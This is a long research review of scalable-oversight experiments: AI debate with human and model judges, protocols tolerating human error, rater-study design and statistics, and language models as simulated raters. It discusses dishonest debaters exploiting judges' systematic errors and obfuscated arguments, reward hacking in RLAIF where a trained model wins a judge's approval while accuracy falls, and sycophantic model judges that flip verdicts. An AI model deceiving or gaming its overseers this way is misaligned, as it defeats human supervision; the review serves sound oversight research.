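Judges have no prior opinions about QuALITY's stories, which are fiction, but they may start out with mistaken beliefs about real subjects. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied this in five experiments with 507 people. Their work followed a 2025 study in which Rahman and colleagues recruited judges with mainstream and sceptical beliefs for debates about COVID-19 and climate change. According to Carro and colleagues, debate improved accuracy in both studies, but by less in the earlier one.

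Carro and colleagues chose ten less familiar subjects, such as quantum computers and supersonic aircraft, on which people's beliefs are likely to be weaker. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. About half chose the wrong one. They then chose between two more specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research and gave up. Next, they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and chose again. Each person judged only one debate. A separate group instead questioned a single copy of the model, in a standard consultancy.

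| What participants did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, before a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate, before a discussion with two language models | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |

The paper's main result is that the share of people who chose the right statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after reading a debate (92 people, p = 0.028). Nineteen switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and 4 switched the other way. But this group started unusually low, which left it more room to improve, and 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing in a group of that size. Members of the two discussion groups also read a debate and answered alone before talking to anyone, so their answers can help check the result.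 Across all three groups, the share rose from 48.5% to 58.6% among 324 people, with 58 switching to the right statement and 25 switching away from it, so reading a debate helped by about 10 points rather than 16.

Consultancy raised people's confidence without making them more accurate. Of its 80 participants, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 switched to the wrong one. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 among the 92 people who read a debate. A developer who judged the methods by how sure people felt would have chosen consultancy. Final accuracy was 57.6% with debate and 48.8% with consultancy, but a difference of this size could easily arise by chance in groups this small.

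Among those in the group of 92 who began with the wrong general belief, the share choosing the right specific statement rose from 20% to 44% with debate, still less than half. Among the others, it rose from 62% to 70%. Neither change was statistically significant by itself after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

Carro and colleagues also conclude that the benefit carries over to related questions. For example, someone who learns from a debate about the 1970s ban that supersonic airliners existed might be more likely to answer correctly about a crash in 2000. The 89 people in this condition scored 58.4% on the related question (interval 49% to 67%), which was not significantly different from guessing in the paper's own test (p = 1.0 after correction). The researchers point out that these people scored about the same as those who answered the original question. But the interval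 for that difference runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better, so the benefit could have carried over in full or not at all.

Even 63% is far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues reported. Carro and colleagues' judges were new to the task, and nothing they read came with verification. In the debate about supersonic flights, one side said that Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976. The other replied that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who has never heard of Concorde can't tell which claim is invented. The researchers also wrote the statements without having experts check them.

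Judges' confidence after a debate at least partly predicted their accuracy. In Carro and colleagues' study, judges were right 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more, as they did for 28% of verdicts. In Khan and colleagues' study, judges were right 94% of the time when they were at least 75% sure, as they were for 65% of verdicts. A developer could train only on the confident verdicts, but would then learn least about the questions people find hardest.

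### Adding more judges

A developer could also ask several people to judge each debate. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Taking a majority vote among judges helps only if the debate has already brought the typical judge's accuracy above 50%, as in Condorcet's jury theorem. A panel of three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time is right 64.8% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the panel's accuracy falls to 35.2%.

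After their experiments, Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three. The majority answer was right in 43.1% of panels before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When the researchers weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Both gains were significant (p = 0.028), and weighted voting had the highest final accuracy of any method in the human experiments.

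Most of these gains came from the debate rather than from voting. The researchers drew the panels from 324 people, who were individually right 58.6% of the time after reading a debate. From that figure, the formula predicts 62.8% accuracy for panels, almost exactly what simple voting achieved. Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in 47 of 72 panels, only two more than simple voting, and sorting the same people into different panels might have removed that difference.

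In one experiment, discussing the debate in small groups did not make people more accurate. They talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes, and accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Discussion can also make people's votes depend on one another, which undermines the reason for having a panel.

Judges can make the same errors even if they never speak to each other. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on 60% of questions, but only 30% of the time on the other 40%, where a common misconception points to the wrong answer. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall, but a panel of three is right 62.4% of the time, compared with 64.8% if the judges were independent. A panel of 101 would be right on nearly all of the easier questions and wrong on nearly all of the misleading ones, so its accuracy would be about 60%, compared with the 98%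 calculated earlier for independent judges. Recruiting people with different backgrounds helps only if they don't share the misconception. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work from 2026 by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, who suggest that diverse juries may make it harder for debaters to exploit judges' systematic errors.

### Designing debate to tolerate systematic error

Systematic human errors also break the mathematical guarantee. In the theory, people answer small questions, and a fixed procedure combines their answers into a verdict on a large one. Asking a small question repeatedly removes random errors but not systematic ones, so the procedure would have to reach its verdict using other questions, without knowing which ones people consistently get wrong.

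In a 2025 post for UK AISI, Irving makes the weaker assumption that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, called ε, and that nobody knows which ones. In the protocol, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob can imitate human errors by choosing up to a fraction ε of all questions and replacing people's answers to them with anything.

If Alice's argument succeeds whatever Bob chooses, its success can't depend on people's actual mistakes, because Bob could have corrected them all. With unlimited debaters, Alice wins exactly when there is an argument that holds up against every set of errors of that size.

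The drawback is that some true statements will lose. Suppose ε is 1%, and a verdict on a new drug depends on a few dozen questions about one enzyme. Those questions are far less than 1% of everything people might have to answer, so Bob can override all of them. An argument is safe only if its support is spread across so many kinds of question that Bob can't override enough of them to defeat it. A reader of the post raised the same worry with an example from computing.

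Irving also notes that the 1% error rate depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters influence which questions reach the judge, and they could steer every debate to the questions people get wrong. A developer could instead record the questions that trained debaters raise and measure errors on those. It would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

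Bob's set of questions would also be far too large to write down. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it, one question at a time, whether to override people's answer. The developer can test the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't override too often. However, the copy has to predict a great deal about the coming debate, and Irving doesn't know how to relax this requirement.

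It is also unclear how anyone would measure ε on questions without known answers. The discussion below the post contains two suggestions. One is to compare ordinary judges' answers with those of expert teams who have much more time. The other is to raise ε until the protocol stops being useful and then lower it slightly. This would show how much error a developer can guard against while keeping the protocol useful, but not how much error there is.

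### Prover–estimator debate

A protocol can tolerate human error and still fail because of obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover–estimator debate in 2025 to deal with these arguments. One system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true, without having to find the false one. The prover can then challenge a probability that looks wrong, and the debate continues on that claim.

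In the false argument with 100 steps, the estimator could give each step a 99% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument doesn't establish its conclusion. A prover who doesn't know where the mistake is can't show that any particular estimate is too low. The dishonest side therefore loses the advantage it would otherwise get from a flaw that nobody can locate.

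The same arithmetic can make an honest prover lose. If a true conclusion depends on all 100 steps, an estimator who lowers the probability of each step by 1% also reduces the conclusion's probability to 37%. The guarantee therefore covers only arguments whose conclusions change little when the probabilities change slightly. An argument supported by several separate lines of evidence may meet this condition, but a long argument that depends on every step does not.

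The protocol also still needs people to answer the small questions well. In their review of earlier work, Carro and colleagues list prover–estimator debate among the theoretical proposals and mention no trial with human judges. Such a trial would have to test whether people can judge claims taken out of a longer argument, and whether they can tell a 99% chance from a certainty, since the whole calculation depends on that distinction.

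### Whether people can still stand in for the debaters

Both the OpenAI team and Michael and colleagues used human debaters. Now that models can debate, it is less clear how useful those trials are.

Failures in trials with human debaters are still informative about AI debate, because if a person can win by shifting a definition or making an argument whose flaw nobody can find, a more capable system can presumably learn to do the same. Successes are weaker evidence. The 84% accuracy of Michael and colleagues' judges depended partly on how well twelve student debaters and a few researchers could lie about a science fiction story. The researchers warn that there may be strong dishonest strategies their debaters didn't discover. Carro and colleagues cite evidence that newer and larger Claude models are more persuasive, so the dishonest side has probably improved since then. The honest side has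 improved as well, and trials with human debaters can't show which has improved more.

Experiments with AI debaters answer only part of this question, because developers train these models to be honest. Khan and colleagues note that this training may make the models better at defending right answers than wrong ones, and that debate might work less well with a model inclined to deceive. Carro and colleagues assigned each copy of Claude a statement to defend, so the debaters could not choose the false claims that people would find hardest to reject.

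Neither team trained its debaters on the verdicts of human judges, although Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed doing so. Researchers only prompted the debaters to argue, so the experiments don't show how people would judge debaters that had learned what misleads them.

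## How to design an experiment on raters

Debate helped judges in some experiments and not in others, partly because the researchers chose different tasks, gave judges different information and compared debate with different alternatives. These choices limit what the result can show, and an experimenter has to make them before recruiting anyone.

### Choosing a task

Experimenters can count raters' mistakes only if they know the right answers. But a developer who had the right answers to the questions that matter would train on them directly. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell therefore suggest starting with questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the raters do not, then moving towards realistic questions.

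They list other conditions for a debate experiment. The wrong answer must be plausible, or the honest side will win however poor the judge is. The debaters must know more than the judge, or the judge might as well answer alone. A complete proof must be too long for one debater to write out. The judge must also be able to check some facts. If only the debaters see a coin land, for example, no argument can help the judge decide whether it came up heads. Finally, nothing except the arguments should reveal which debater is lying. People may hesitate when they invent a story, but an AI system may not, so an experiment whose judges rely on hesitation would make debate look safer than it is.

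Irving and Askell built a game that meets most of these conditions. Two debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see. One debater tells the truth about the animal and the other lies. Both can draw rectangles to show where they claim to see an ear or a brick wall, but the judge sees only the rectangles. At the end, each debater may reveal one pixel, which is the only part of the debate that cannot be a lie. The honest debater tries to narrow the disagreement to smaller and smaller areas until one pixel can settle it. In informal play, the honest debater usually won.

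However, a judge can ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. The honest player only has to look at the picture, while the liar has to invent a consistent one quickly. The judge will probably pick the right player, but only because people are slow at lying. Irving and Askell could not tell whether honest players would still win against a trained AI system, so they were wary of running a full experiment without a more careful design.

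The conditions also conflict. If the experimenter can easily establish the answer, the judge may be able to guess it. Experts can debate realistic questions in science or law, but they are hard to recruit and may have little practice at lying. Having judges read a finished transcript prevents them from hearing a liar hesitate, but also from asking about something they have misunderstood.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) met many of the conditions by using detective stories. One language model accused the culprit, and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious. Judges read the debate but not the story, and the researchers told both models not to invent facts. The task had known answers and plausible wrong ones, and no person had to lie. But the experiment used only four stories, so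 one unusual story could strongly affect the result.

Better models have made suitable tasks harder to find, because raters have nothing to catch if the model is always right. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks related to AI oversight that had at least 90% reliable answers and on which a test model scored below 70%. They reviewed more than forty datasets and used eight. The most common reason for rejecting a dataset was that the model did too well. On a test of spotting hidden backdoors in code, for example, it scored 95.8%. Choosing questions that are hard for models will also make people look more useful than they would on ordinary questions.

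On questions about values, an experimenter may know only part of the right answer. Irving and Askell give the example of deciding which job applicants to call back. Nobody knows whether an employer should call a particular applicant, but most people agree the decision should not depend on whether the applicant's name sounds Black or white. An experimenter could put different names on the same résumé and test whether a debate makes the name matter less. This would measure one systematic error without a complete set of right answers.

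### Making the rater the weaker party

To learn how people would supervise a system more capable than they are, experimenters have to put raters at a disadvantage. The simplest way is to hide a text from them, as Michael et al. and Khan et al. did with stories. This gives the experimenter close control, but the raters lack only information and could answer most questions after reading the story. If a system were more capable than every rater, they could see all its evidence and still be unable to follow its reasoning.

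Another way is "sandwiching", which Cotra proposed in the 2021 post *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. The experimenter picks a task that the model can do better than one group of people but worse than a group of experts. The non-experts use the oversight method being tested to try to get good work out of the model. Bowman and colleagues describe a full version in which the experts then compare the resulting model with one trained under their own careful supervision. They simplified this by not training the model during the experiment.

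*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the idea to software. A user with little knowledge of software development guides a model as it writes a list of requirements for a program. The list is much easier to assess than the finished program. The method works better the smaller the gap is between what non-experts and experts get from the model.

A commenter on Cotra's post objected that the most likely failure is a system that looks good to its supervisors without being good, and that human feedback alone cannot reveal this. A reply endorsed keeping the experts entirely out of training as a safeguard, which gives the model no chance to learn what pleases the people who grade it.

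This safeguard works only while some experts can recognise the model's mistakes, so it fails once a system outclasses every expert. If the experts miss the same mistakes as the non-experts, the experimenters will count those mistakes as successes.

People can also play the part of the AI. Irving and Askell took this idea from "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which a person secretly operates what looks like a computer system. In their version, the judges would know that a person is playing the AI. AISI still recommends this approach for protocols that language models cannot yet carry out.

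The main danger with human debaters is that they may be worse at lying than at telling the truth. Honest debaters would then win, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that lying is a losing strategy. Irving and Askell suggest letting debaters practise against one another and keeping the winners, though a better dishonest strategy might still exist. Human debaters also cannot do everything an AI system can. AISI points out that cross-examination relies on copies of a debater, so experimenters cannot fully reproduce it with people. People also cannot make arguments that are too hard for any human judge to follow.

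### Choosing a baseline

An experimenter also has to decide what a new method should beat. An experiment by Recchia and colleagues, in which people questioned GPT-3.5 about unfamiliar subjects, shows how much this matters. Suppose the new method is to read an argument for each answer before questioning the model. People who did this were right 73% of the time.

| Baseline | Accuracy | What the comparison tests |
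|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgment | 55% | Whether the method is better than no help |
| Consultancy with assigned answers | 50% for a judge who always agrees | Whether it protects against a model that argues for the wrong answer half the time |
| Open consultancy | 69% | Whether it improves on questioning a model that picks its own answer |
| Plain deference | 75% | Whether people add anything to the model's accuracy |

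The method beats unaided judgment by 18 points but falls 2 points short of plain deference. A paper that reported only the first comparison would make it look like a success. (The differences from open consultancy and deference were not significant. Recchia and colleagues did not run a consultancy with assigned answers, so the table gives its expected score for a judge who always agrees.)

Open consultancy is closest to how people normally use AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a kind of consultancy. Open consultancy also allows a cleaner comparison with debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the consultancy has no critic, but the model never has to argue for an answer it considers false, so any advantage for debate is more likely to come from the critic.

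In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which an oversight method beat open consultancy. Their version of this baseline may still be too easy to beat, because they only prompted the consultant to be convincing. Roger, who introduced the term "open consultancy" in 2024, wanted researchers to train the consultant to be convincing.

Plain deference takes none of the raters' time, so a less accurate method is usually not worth using. It can be worth using when some mistakes matter much more than others. If one of a model's 100 outputs is dangerous, deference accepts all 100 and is right 99% of the time. A method that catches the dangerous output but wrongly rejects three good ones is right only 97% of the time, yet a developer might reasonably prefer it.

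Whatever the baseline, the groups should differ only in the help they get. Shi and colleagues found two violations in their own data. In one dataset, they accidentally included older answers, so about seven people voted on each question without help and only about three with help. Larger panels tend to be more accurate, and the difference in panel size alone made the help look harmful. In another dataset, their software discarded answers that people had not typed in a strict format. It dropped 25.8% of the unaided answers but only 0.08% of those from one assisted group, whose screen enforced the format. This difference explained most of that group's apparent advantage.

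The researchers corrected both problems, but they had recruited the groups in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random. Some of the remaining differences may therefore come from who took part.

### What to measure

Total accuracy can stay almost the same while raters get worse at catching mistakes. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, one of the assisted groups saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, with a short reason for each. The most common answer among three raters was right 62.5% of the time without this help and 61.7% with it. But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% where Sonnet was wrong, and rose by 7.3 points where Sonnet was right. The help removed almost half of the raters' useful corrections, which are the main reason to employ raters.

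Experimenters should make this split using the advice that raters saw. Shi and colleagues instead used Sonnet's answers from a separate run. In that run, Sonnet could search the web for some questions, which the assistant could not do. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, the model sometimes switched to the right answer while talking to a participant, so the label "the model was wrong" did not always match what that person had read.

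When raters accept or reject a single output, the experimenter should report the share of bad outputs they accept (the false positive rate) separately from the share of good outputs they reject. In one of Shi and colleagues' tasks, raters judged whether an AI agent's plans were safe. Panels missed 10.3% of the detailed unsafe plans without help and 18.8% when they saw Sonnet's suggestions. They also judged safe plans more accurately with the suggestions, so a combined figure would partly hide the increase in missed unsafe plans.

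Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, matters if a developer plans to give confident answers more weight. But good calibration does not prove that raters are catching mistakes. If a model is right 75% of the time, a rater who always accepts its answer with 75% confidence is perfectly calibrated but never corrects it. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, people who had not read opposed arguments mostly deferred to a model that was usually right. Their stated probabilities scored better than those of people who had read the arguments (0.329 against 0.376, where lower is better), but they were less accurate when the model was wrong.

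To run the consistency checks that Ghafouri and colleagues propose, an experimenter has to include repeated and reworded questions from the start and record who gave each answer.

An experimenter has to measure persuasion separately from accuracy, because if a trick works equally well for the right and wrong sides, its effects on accuracy cancel out. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side of their detective debates to include jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy or an early claim meant to anchor the judge. They rewrote the side that accused the culprit in some cases and the other side in others, then measured how far verdicts moved towards the rewritten side. The shift was 8.6 percentage points (interval 2.9 to 14.2). They had kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six language models, so ordinary jargon or extra length may have a smaller effect.

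### Testing a model trained on the answers

Developers care most about how a model behaves after training on raters' answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured this with a language model as the judge. They trained a stronger model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when the judge accepted its solutions. They knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress. As training continued, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell.

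In another version, a critic argued against each solution before the judge decided. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and stayed near its peak for much longer. On a task without known answers, a developer cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so this stability may matter more than the extra 2 points.

An experiment that measured only the judge's accuracy at the start would not have shown this benefit, because the judge became less reliable as the model learned its weaknesses. It also might not have shown that the critic could win by writing very long objections. In early trials, the critic learned to do this and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long text. Kenton and colleagues prevented this with a 150-word limit.

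Few researchers take this step with people, because training needs many verdicts. Suppose a small training run produces 20,000 outputs and a person needs five minutes to judge each one. At $15 an hour, one verdict per output would take about 1,670 hours and cost $25,000. The experimenter would have to pay again for the comparison method. Kenton and colleagues used eight verdicts per solution, which would bring each run to $200,000.

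A reward model can replace the raters during training, as in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, but the trained model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model that no person has. Chandna and colleagues' reanalysis also showed that the result can depend on what text the models receive. Bansal and colleagues used an easier test, asking people to judge the outputs that a reward model scores highest. This shows some of what training would favour, but not what a model might learn over thousands of steps.

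### How many raters to recruit

Suppose an experimenter wants to detect a rise in false positives from 40% to 50%, with an 80% chance of success and the usual 5% significance level. If two separate groups judge the outputs and every judgment is independent, each group needs about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385 judgments

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the difference. The middle term measures how much the answers vary by chance, and the last is the square of the difference. Detecting a rise of 5 points instead of 10 would take about four times as many judgments.

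One person's judgments are rarely independent, because some people accept more outputs than others. If each person gives 10 judgments and the correlation between them is 0.1, the experimenter has to multiply the total by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. Each group then needs about 730 judgments, or 73 people. With 50 judgments per person, each group would still need about 45 people, and no number of judgments per person would bring this below 39.

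These figures count only judgments of wrong outputs, since a right output cannot produce a false positive. If the model is wrong a quarter of the time, each person must judge 40 outputs to provide 10 useful judgments. The experimenter could show a higher proportion of wrong outputs, but this might make raters unusually alert. AISI expects people who audit AI systems to see work that is nearly all fine, which makes it hard to stay attentive.

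An experiment that compares two kinds of output usually needs fewer raters if each rater judges both kinds, because a lenient rater is lenient with both. But raters may improve or tire as they go, so the experimenter has to vary which kind comes first.

Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 people across their five conditions, assuming a medium-sized effect and testing whether it depended on people's prior beliefs. But by the formula above, detecting the roughly 9-point difference they found between debate and consultancy would take about 500 people per group, and they had 92 and 80. We therefore can't conclude much about whether debate is better from the lack of a statistically significant difference.

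Recchia and colleagues got a more informative null result in their second experiment, in which freelancers researched GPT-4's answers. The team calculated in advance that the experiment would have a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about 8 points. They found no improvement, so the lists of research questions probably did not help by as much as 8 points.

An experiment can also have many judgments but few raters. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, 11 people made at least 1,920 unaided judgments of agents' plans. If the correlation between one person's judgments was 0.1, these gave about as much information as 100 independent judgments. The paper's main error bars account for the choice of questions but not the choice of people, so the rise in missed unsafe plans is less certain than the error bars suggest.

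### Who the raters are and how they work

Many experimenters recruit crowdworkers, who may be less careful than professional raters. Recchia and colleagues worried about this with their first group, recruited through the website Prolific. For their second experiment, they chose freelancers who had already done a small version of the task reliably. Neither group did better than simple deference would have. This suggests that carelessness was not the only problem, but the two experiments differed in other ways too. A direct test would give both kinds of rater the same task.

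Liu and colleagues excluded 31 of 400 participants for failing a question about the story or reading faster than 400 words a minute. Removing careless participants makes the effect of the arguments easier to see, but the result may not apply to a workforce that includes careless raters.

Short sessions can also mislead. In Jain and colleagues' study, the benefit of AI-selected quotations largely disappeared as the fact-checkers gained practice. But offering raters more time is not enough by itself. Recchia and colleagues told their second wave of freelancers that they could spend more than 20 minutes on a question, but few did.

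Raters may also use AI without telling the experimenter. Suppose people are right 55% of the time alone and 71% with the method under test, but 40% of the "unaided" group copy a chatbot that is right 75% of the time. That group will score 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 75% = 63%, and the method will appear to add 8 points instead of 16. The copied answers will also share the chatbot's mistakes.

Recchia and colleagues told their freelancers not to use generative AI and had them record their screens. Shi and colleagues banned outside help in one task, but the other instructions they checked neither allowed nor banned web searches, and they do not know how many people searched. The unaided panels' mistakes correlated less with the models' mistakes (0.41) than the two models' mistakes did with each other (0.60). The panels were therefore probably not just copying similar models, though this evidence is weak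 and some individuals could have been.

Experimenters can also mislead themselves by trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked. Preregistration, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before seeing the data, makes this easier to spot. Recchia and colleagues preregistered three main tests of their research lists, and none was significant. Without a plan, they could have presented the lists' apparent harm in the first wave as their main finding.

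A plan can also contain mistakes. Recchia and colleagues had to correct logical errors in the plan for their first experiment, and some of the statistical models they had chosen were too complex for the data. They reported these changes and also gave results from simpler models.

Liu and colleagues planned for about 80 people to see each of their four persuasive tricks. All four seemed to move verdicts towards the rewritten side, by 7 to 11 points, but only the combined effect was significant (p = 0.002). They had preregistered the combined test as their main one, so readers can rule out that they pooled the data only after the separate tests had failed.

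## Whether language models can stand in for human raters

Many researchers use a language model in place of human raters because human verdicts are slow and expensive to collect. The model answers in seconds, does not tire, and can judge the same output again under new instructions with no memory of the first time. But an experimenter who wants to use a model to learn about people needs one that reproduces people's errors as well as their average verdict.

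Suppose people accept 40% of wrong outputs when they work alone and 50% when an AI assistant helps them. A model judge that accepts 45% in both conditions matches people's average and is within 5 points of them in each condition, but an experimenter who relied on it would conclude that the assistant does no harm.

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) explain in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that even small labeling errors bias a study's estimates whenever the errors vary with the thing being studied. They cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues, who replaced human labels with model labels that were 90% accurate. The resulting estimate was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

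### Simulated raters in AlpacaFarm

An early attempt to imitate human raters shows how average agreement can mislead. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, used GPT-4 and other models to choose the better output in each pair. A thousand simulated judgments cost $6, about a fiftieth of what human judgments cost. The simulated raters agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, nearly as often as a fourth person did (66%).

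GPT-4 with a single prompt, however, was much more consistent than people. A further GPT-4 judgment disagreed with the majority of three earlier ones about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people. This difference affected training. When Dubois and colleagues trained models on people's choices, the models' outputs won more comparisons at first, then fewer as the models learned to exploit the reward model. The decline did not appear when they trained on GPT-4's choices, so a developer relying on those would have concluded that it was safe to keep training.

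The researchers made the decline reappear by using 13 differently prompted simulated raters and flipping a quarter of their choices at random. They suspect that variation in people's answers causes part of the real decline by making the reward model worse. But random flips add only random error, so a simulator can reproduce the decline without sharing any of people's systematic biases.

The simulator ranked training methods well, with a correlation of 0.98 between its ranking of 11 systems and the ranking based on people, but its noisy choices were poor training data. People preferred the outputs of a model trained on those choices to an older OpenAI model's 43% of the time, about the same as before that training (44%). This rose to 50% when the model was trained on GPT-4's consistent choices instead, and to 55% when it was trained on people's. A developer who wants useful labels therefore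 needs a different simulator from an experimenter who wants to study raters.

### Predicting how people divide

A later paper, *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), tests directly whether models can predict people's disagreements. It gave 45 models questions from 20 datasets, including moral dilemmas, surveys and labelling tasks, and asked them what share of a group would choose each answer. A perfect prediction scores 100, and predicting an equal split among the answers scores 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0.

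If people split 80 to 20 between two answers, predicting an equal split is 30 points off. A score of 40 then corresponds to an error of about 18 points, such as predicting 62 to 38 or 98 to 2. Larger models did better, which suggests that current ones would beat this score, but more time to reason did not help. The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant improved predictions on questions where people mostly agreed, but worsened them on questions where people were divided, which are often the ones developers most need raters for.

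Models seem to find the same items difficult as human raters do. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), thirteen models disagreed with human coders mainly on texts that also divided the coders. This could help a developer decide which items to send to several people, even if a model cannot predict how those people will split.

Matching the level of agreement between people can also be a low bar. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compared a model's scores with the average of three human raters. The correlation was 0.58 for an image-generation task, but only 0.17 for writing outreach messages and 0.16 for inventing acronyms. Overall, the model agreed with the raters about as well as they agreed with one another. On the last two tasks, this is weak evidence that the model measures what people value.

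### Repeating human experiments with models

A rater experiment usually tests whether a change in the task alters people's answers. Hullman and colleagues describe a test by Cui and colleagues, who reran 156 psychology and management studies with language models as participants. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But they produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people, and they exaggerated effect sizes.

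False positives from simulated experiments would be a serious problem, because several of the most useful findings about raters are null results. For example, GPT-4's lists of research questions did not help the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study, but a simulated version of that experiment might well have found a benefit. One likely reason for such false positives is that models' answers vary less than people's, which makes small differences look significant.

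A model may also reproduce a famous bias because its training data included descriptions of the original experiment. Researchers can check for this by using new scenarios, but a review of 53 comparisons between models and people found only one study that had done so.

Models also have biases. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, had seven model judges score answers before and after changes that left the content intact, such as adding a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. Unfavourable notes lowered scores more than favourable ones raised them. In a check with people, rewriting an answer to change its length or tone did not affect how good they thought it was. An experimenter who finds that a model judge responds to such a cue still has to test whether people do.

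### Telling a model that it chose the other output

Wu found that people rarely notice when an experimenter swaps the output they chose. To see whether models would be more reliable, Wu asked fifteen models to choose one output from each of 200 pairs and explain each choice. In the next message, Wu calmly told the model that it had chosen the other output and asked what made that output stronger. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time.

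In a second condition, the message described the model's choice correctly, then said the other output was much better and the model should reconsider. The median model switched 91.4% of the time. This figure excludes two of the fifteen models because a coding error had mixed their results from the two conditions.

In a third condition, the models gave their choice without reasons before Wu misreported it. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false statements, up from 1.5%. Three other models became significantly worse, but six still caught nearly every false statement. Some models apparently relied on their written reasons to recognise the mistake, while others needed only the outputs and their choice.

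People and models failed in different circumstances. The people had to remember what they had picked, whereas the models still had both outputs and their own answer in their context. People missed 91% of swaps and models yielded to an opinion 91.4% of the time, but the similarity is a coincidence because these are different kinds of failure. The experiment didn't put people under similar pressure, so it can't show whether they would have resisted it better.

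A model judge that changes its verdict to match a second opinion nine times out of ten adds little to that opinion, though changing the verdict can be reasonable when two outputs are close. Developers who use model judges should keep any hint of the preferred answer out of the instructions.

### Model judges in debates

Model judges let researchers compare debate with other methods on far more tasks than would be practical with human judges. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran about five million model calls across nine tasks, including reading, mathematics and logic. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and either the same model or one of three weaker models judged.

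Judges were more accurate with debate than with standard consultancy. Debate was clearly better than having the judge answer alone only when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. On the other tasks it helped a little or not at all, and the weakest judge did better alone. This resembles the human results, in which debate helped most when judges had no access to the story.

In open consultancy, judges tended to believe the consultant whether it was right or wrong. A debate opponent made them much better at catching wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting right ones. If people respond the same way, debate could be worth using even when it does not raise overall accuracy. However, this study included no human judges and no training.

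In their debate experiments, Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from model judges, in addition to those from human judges. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after a debate. In the last column, the judges were told to hold a general belief about the subject, which was correct in half the cases and wrong in the other half. Asterisks mark significant changes.

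| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

The paper's title states that people correct their judgments through debate but weaker models do not. However, the main group of people began at 41.3% accuracy, so they had far more to learn. GPT-5.2 made 37% fewer errors after debate, while the people made 28% fewer. The other models' results suggest that debate is unreliable for judges that already know most of the facts, but they cannot show how those models would judge a subject as unfamiliar to them as these subjects were to people.

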